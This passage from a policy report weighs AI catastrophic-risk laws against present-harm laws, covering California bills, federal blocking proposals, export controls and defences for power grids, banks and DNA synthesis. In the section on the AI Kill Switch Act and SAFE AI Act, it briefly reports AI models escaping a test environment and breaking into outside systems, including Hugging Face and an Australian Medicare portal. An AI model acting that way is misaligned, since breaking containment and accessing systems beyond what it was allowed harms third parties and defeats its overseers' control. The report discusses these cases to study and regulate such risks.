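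Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, not legislators or funders. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated the study as refuting the whole claim that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is more careful. It accepts the finding as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

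Warnings of extinction may draw little public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations, so they are interested in what persuades people, which may differ from what informs them.

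### Hearings, staff and research money

There is much less evidence about institutions. In autumn 2023, a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the US Senate held nine forums on AI. One was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Catastrophic risk did not dominate the forums, but a count of meetings doesn't show which arguments senators acted on.

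Money is harder to trace, partly because spending on one subject doesn't always reduce spending on another. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might never have paid for an audit of hiring software. Crowding out is more likely in a public agency, where a fixed number of staff have to choose what to work on.

In February 2025, for example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore dropped algorithmic discrimination but kept two other documented harms, fraud and child sexual abuse.

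The Trump administration made a similar choice in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the institute's guidance on AI risk. It also called for tests of whether frontier models could help with weapons or hacking. But the administration opposes disparate-impact liability in general, so it would probably have cut the references even if nobody had worried about AI catastrophe.

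### What California passed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). The announcement lists 18, nine of which concern faked media or digital replicas of real people, including four about sexual images. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, counted 38 AI bills that reached the governor's desk. The deepfake bills became law and the main catastrophe bill did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about catastrophe crowded out concern about present harms.

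SB 1047 also did not stop state legislatures from working on other AI bills. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI bills in 45 states that year, of which 90 had become law. It also noted that a federal judge had already blocked one of California's new laws on political deepfakes.

Bills on discrimination did worse than those on deepfakes. California's bill against biased hiring and rental software, which legislators considered alongside SB 1047, failed at the end of August 2024 after amendments narrowed it to employment. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to manage workers. A critic could fairly point out that he vetoed a bill about decisions employers were already making after signing a law about disasters that had not happened.

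Opposition from business explains at least part of this, and it affected both agendas. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. The workplace bill also came back in a different form, as the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely mainly on one, a person has to check the decision against other information. Labour unions sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). No other state had such a ban when Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reviewed the bill in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Alajaji (2026),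 in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counted it among the year's victories for digital rights.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the same day's package of laws, which also addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. One law requires developers of software that advises doctors to take reasonable steps against foreseeable bias. Another updates the rules against digital impersonation. A third requires gene-synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out, which is a defence against biological weapons.

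| | Catastrophic risk | Deepfakes | Discrimination and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Veto of SB 1047; law requiring a study of AI threats to infrastructure | Nine laws on faked media and digital replicas | Failure of the hiring and rental bill; limits on health insurers' use of AI |
| California, 2025 | SB 53 | Stronger law against deepfake pornography | Veto of the first workplace bill; new civil-rights rules for hiring software |
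| California, 2026 | Gene-synthesis screening | Stronger law against digital impersonation | Human check on automated dismissals; duty to reduce bias in clinical software |
| Congress, to December 2026 | No law | Take It Down Act | No law |

California passed many laws on present harms in the years when it debated catastrophe most, which suggests that catastrophe bills weren't displacing the others. The record can't show what would have passed if nobody had introduced SB 1047, and the discrimination bill's supporters might have had more help without it.

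### The bargain over state laws

The best evidence for crowding out comes from Congress, which has considered federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for limits on state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill of this kind in June 2026. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

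The effect on discrimination laws would depend on whom each law regulates. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a draft that would not directly cover most companies that merely use AI. California's rule on dismissals binds employers, so it would probably survive a ban on state laws about model development. A duty on developers to reduce bias in clinical software would be more vulnerable. If courts applied the ban to that duty, the state would lose a protection against bias and get federal rules on catastrophic risk in return.

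People concerned about present harms and people concerned about catastrophe both criticized the draft bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported objections from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

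In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version of the bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Depending on its breadth, the override could remove Colorado's rules on loans and hiring or affect only state laws on frontier models.

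Congress has passed neither draft. As of early December, all three main frontier bills would have left stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The drafts show how a legislator could trade protection against discrimination for protection against catastrophe, but nobody has yet made that trade. The AI industry and the Trump administration have also long wanted to override state laws, since before they offered any rules on catastrophic risk in return.

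### Duties that serve both agendas

Some legal duties, such as incident reporting, can help with either kind of harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator can therefore learn about a blackout and a case of discrimination through the same mechanism, even if different specialists have to investigate them.

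Audits could work in a similar way. Two California laws of September 2026 create a public registry of AI auditors and set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition seems broad enough to cover both a developer's catastrophic-risk plan and a chatbot company's duties to children. OpenAI supported the laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Connecticut and Virginia already had comparable laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State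 AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Legislators could also write whistleblower protection to cover both catastrophic and present harms. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, but an engineer who discovers that a hiring model marks down older applicants would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Recommendations that California's governor published in November 2026 would go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing from training through to deployment, and wider incident reporting. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered algorithmic discrimination. The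 proposals emphasise dangerous models, and whether they would also reduce bias depends on what the state puts in the standards.

### Small harms that add up to a large one

Another way to join the agendas is to argue that present harms can themselves lead to catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that existing AI could worsen other existential risks by damaging society's ability to deal with them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed the idea by distinguishing two routes to disaster. The *decisive* route is a single catastrophic event, such as the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Many smaller disruptions make up the *accumulative* route, weakening institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

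Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to agree on facts, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has put many people out of work. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse in the blackout. People who no longer trust official information ignore instructions or riot. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

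Gradual weakening could make a society much more vulnerable to shocks. For example, if a society can survive any shock smaller than 5 on some scale, and shocks follow an exponential distribution with an average size of 1, about 0.7% of shocks would be too large to survive. If fraud, disinformation and unemployment lower the limit to 4, the figure rises to about 1.8%. In this example, a 20% loss of resilience makes collapse more than two and a half times as likely, even though the shocks are no worse.

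Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's economies are far more closely connected, as Covid showed. The second is that the interactions are too complex to predict. She sees this as a reason to monitor them, and proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share warnings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

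Kasirzadeh's story makes her argument plausible but does not test it. The story requires a simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents, which would be even harder to coordinate than the American blackout that GovAI studied. She gives no probability and calls for computer simulations to examine the idea further. She also accepts that only some social harms could contribute to a collapse, so her argument gives no reason to protect a woman in a deepfake unless the case is part of a wider harm that could do so, even though the woman's claim to protection doesn't depend on that.

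A more modest version is easier to defend. For example, widespread fraud could contribute to a financial crisis, so a law that reduced fraud would also lower the probability of a catastrophe.

### Where the agendas still conflict

Shared reporting systems save some money, but a regulator that can afford one more specialist still has to choose between a virologist and an expert on employment discrimination, who can't easily do each other's work.

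Measures against catastrophe can also cause present harms. To catch someone who wants help with a nerve agent, a developer has to screen the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Stricter screening might prevent an attack, but it would extend the kind of surveillance that many critics of AI already oppose. Limits on who sees flagged conversations and how long the developer keeps them would reduce the intrusion, though they might make a slow, careful plot harder to notice.

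The effect of publishing model weights is harder to predict. Keeping them secret makes it harder for criminals to remove a model's safeguards, but it makes outside researchers who look for bias more dependent on the company. For image models, secrecy could serve both agendas, because people who download the weights can make sexual deepfakes on their own computers, where no company can block the request.

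## Would the proposed laws prevent these scenarios?

A law written to prevent a catastrophe can fail if the people most able to cause one never use a model it covers, or if it only requires a report afterwards. Its value depends on what it requires developers to do, and on whether utilities, banks and laboratory suppliers could reduce the danger more by protecting themselves.

### From publishing plans to blocking models

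California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law lets officials reject a weak plan or stop a release.

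Laws like these can prevent a disaster only indirectly. A developer may take more care when outsiders can read its promises and the state can fine it for breaking them, and an incident report may help officials warn others. But a developer can comply while taking few precautions if that is all its plan promises.

The EU's code of practice is more demanding. A developer that signs it has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test its models for the four risks the code specifies, and hold back any model that exceeds the limit. It must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. The main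 weakness is that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk.

Congress is considering stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes a House bill on emergency shutdowns and a draft by Anthropic.

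| Law or proposal | What developers must do | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Nobody, under this law | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with faster reports | Nobody, under this law | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk, report incidents | European Commission | In force |
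| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Undergo independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Commerce Department | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards, admit government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the means to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
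| Anthropic's draft | Undergo evaluation by registered outsiders | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Not introduced |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan said the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded her to work on it with Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which varied developers' duties based on their size and would have replaced state rules with national ones. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

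The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before companies use them, even internally. The timing matters because the 2026 incidents in Australia and the UK both happened before any public release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could have covered the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

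Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. At the rate AISI estimated before Mythos, the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, gives the thresholds as more than $100 million in computing power and at least $500 million in annual revenue from the systems. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, twenty times SB 53's maximum per violation. It would also have to preserve model weights and logs so investigators could work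 out what had happened.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Export controls used as a licence

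The US government has already stopped two models without any of these bills. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Representative Ted Lieu attributed the decision to the models' hacking ability.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, sometimes including those inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality may therefore have to switch a model off for everyone. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this approach official.

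The June order shows that a government can act within days, which is faster than any other process described here. But developers had no published standard to meet. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration's testing framework was still unpublished in November. An official could use such a power against a company the president dislikes as easily as against a dangerous model, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

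The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its framework would cover companies that trained models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic (2026) recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk.

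The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress had a narrower test. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Under its terms, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if all of these conditions held:

- The risk was foreseeable and imminent.
- It involved more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
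- It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

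Critics mainly complain that the government would act too late. "Imminent" usually describes a particular event about to happen, but a model can be dangerous well before anyone plans an attack. Biology experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic at 1.5%, which would be a serious danger, but few judges would call it imminent.

By the time a biological attack was imminent, the attacker would probably already have the model's advice, so blocking the model would achieve little. An ongoing cyberattack might still depend on the model from hour to hour, which would make a late order to block it more useful. But the draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours.

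There is also a reasonable case for a narrow trigger. Blocking a model that thousands of businesses use is expensive, and tests for rare dangers produce many false alarms. Suppose officials test 1,000 models, of which ten would each contribute to a disaster. The tests catch nine of the ten but also flag 99 of the 990 safe models, so more than nine in ten of the 108 flagged models are harmless. If blocking each flagged model costs society $1 billion, the total is $108 billion.

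That would be worthwhile if each disaster would cost $100 billion, because it would prevent $900 billion in losses. If each would cost $10 billion, it would prevent only $90 billion and wouldn't be worthwhile. Officials should therefore need less certainty to stop a larger disaster, but Anthropic's draft requires the same imminence for a $1 billion loss as for a pandemic.

A court hearing would also protect developers from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic had reason to want after June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears government enforcement against itself more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The consultant Mark Neely (2026) was more positive in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. He thought a court-enforceable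 test was far more useful than voluntary principles, but questioned whether a regulated company should write it.

The draft's evaluators might not provide much warning either. They could certify themselves, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

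Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in its June framework. That claim is hard to accept, at least for the trigger, because a significant risk need not be imminent.

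### Models that nobody can recall

The blocking powers described here all work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because an order to the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Export controls don't help much, since they generally don't apply to technology that is already public.

The laws may also be hard to apply to foreign developers. California can fine a Chinese company that offers a frontier model in the state, but may struggle to collect the money or inspect the company's records. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and some fall below California's computing threshold. European law could cover more of them, because its threshold is lower and, as CSIS notes, regulators can also designate smaller models. But if European regulators ordered a model withdrawn, people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

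Restricting the best closed models may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Suppose a restriction lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, but an equally capable downloadable model appears six months later. The restriction prevents $500 million in expected losses during those six months and none afterwards. The delay would be worth more if governments used it to improve defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

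A law could require developers to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights. For downloadable models, this would be much more useful than a shutdown rule, because the developer can't prevent misuse once the weights are published. The requirement would still bind only developers within the law's jurisdiction.

### What would protect a power grid

The state hacking units most able to attack a grid need an American company's chatbot least, because they can train or download other models, or work without AI, as Russian hackers did in Ukraine. Developers have more power over criminals who depend on their services. For instance, Anthropic could have cut off the attacker who had Claude explore a Mexican water utility's network if it had noticed in time.

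SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may leave out such human-directed attacks. A developer can voluntarily cover them in its safety plan, but officials would need to change the law to require every plan to cover them.

The size of attack that triggers a safeguard also matters. GovAI concluded that a $100 billion attack on the American grid is a poor trigger for costly measures designed only for attacks of that size, and that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold. A developer that waited for the $100 billion threshold could act too late, because no single test result would show that a model had reached it.

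At the rate of losses in GovAI's larger scenario, $10 billion corresponds to about 10 million people without power for a week. SB 53's figure is even lower, at $1 billion, which makes sense for a duty to plan and test. But if the government blocked every model that could contribute to a $1 billion blackout, it might block many useful ones, including those that utilities use to find their own weaknesses.

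Utilities must already follow security standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. The standards require utilities to control access to important computers, for example, and to plan for recovery after an attack. In June 2025 the commission approved another standard, which requires utilities to monitor activity inside their most important control networks, with the first deadline in 2028.

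That monitoring would make a simultaneous attack on many utilities harder to hide. It would work equally well against a Chinese model, a stolen one or a human hacker.

NERC's standards mainly cover the high-voltage network and leave most local distribution to the states. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 broke into regional distribution companies. A similar attack in the United States could hit equipment that the federal standards don't cover. Congress or the states could close that gap without regulating AI models.

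### What would protect the financial system

The duties placed on AI developers would help most against AI-assisted break-ins at banks and least against a crash in which trading programs all sell at once. In such a crash, every model might be working as its developer intended, and a safety plan for each model wouldn't show that a hundred funds had given their models similar instructions. Exchanges and bank supervisors can see more of this, and their limits on trading and borrowing apply whether a fund uses an American model, a downloadable Chinese one or no AI at all.

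The failure of a shared supplier is also mainly a matter for bank supervisors. Since 1962 American regulators have had the power to examine companies that perform important services for banks. Banks must report serious computer incidents to their regulators within 36 hours, sooner than SB 53's usual 15 days.

The EU went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It lets European financial authorities supervise critical technology suppliers directly, and national authorities can in some cases make banks stop using a supplier that ignores recommendations. The first list of 19 suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If banks come to depend on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, supervisors will have to decide when to add those companies. Britain has similar powers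 but had not designated any suppliers by April 2026.

An emergency shutdown could also cut off banks that rely on the model to defend themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce this danger by allowing smaller steps, such as suspending suspicious accounts or limiting what the model can do. A bank that runs its own copy of a downloadable model can keep using it after the developer's service stops.

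### What would stop a weapon

Developers can do more about biological weapons than about the other two scenarios. A novice seeking help with a virus gains most from the best models. A few companies run those models on their own computers and can block such requests. The damage from an epidemic is also hard to reverse, so even a short delay has value.

However, SB 53 and RAISE don't require any particular safeguard. A developer could comply with a much weaker classifier than Anthropic's, as long as its plan described the classifier accurately. The SAFE AI Act's compulsory safety standards might set a minimum, but neither that Act nor the other proposals would necessarily cover small, specialised biology models.

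Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence also needs the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This defence works whichever AI model, if any, advised the customer. Many American suppliers already did these checks voluntarily before California's gene-synthesis law of September 2026, which makes them compulsory.

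Screening has failed in tests. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that AI design tools could alter known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

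A state law also can't bind every foreign supplier, and some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA. An expert with such a machine might avoid both a chatbot's safeguards and a supplier's checks. A novice would find it harder to avoid either, so the two measures work best together. The biology experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave their lower estimate assuming both measures were in place.

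DNA screening does not prevent people from making nerve gas. The comparable defence against chemical weapons is to control their ingredients and secure the places that store them. The United States had a federal programme that required high-risk chemical facilities to protect dangerous materials from theft, but Congress let it expire in July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. Legislators worried about AI-assisted chemical attacks could restore that programme without first settling any argument about AI.

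### Costs and enforcement so far

No public study has measured what SB 53 costs a frontier developer. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This suggests the law adds little cost for those companies. But a law that mostly requires what they already do will reduce the danger only a little, unless some competitors would otherwise ignore the practices or companies that follow them now would later stop.

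Under the expected-loss test, such a law needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. If five developers each spent an extra $10 million a year on compliance, the law would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or of a $10 billion disaster by 0.5 points. Compulsory approval could cost far more because it might delay useful products, so it would have to prevent proportionally more harm.

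The laws have little enforcement record to judge them by, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public in its first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety plan required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it required the safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The dispute exposed a weakness in enforcing companies' own promises, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague one.

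New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and no fine has been publicly reported. The electricity industry has a longer record of enforcement. In 2019, for example, NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards.
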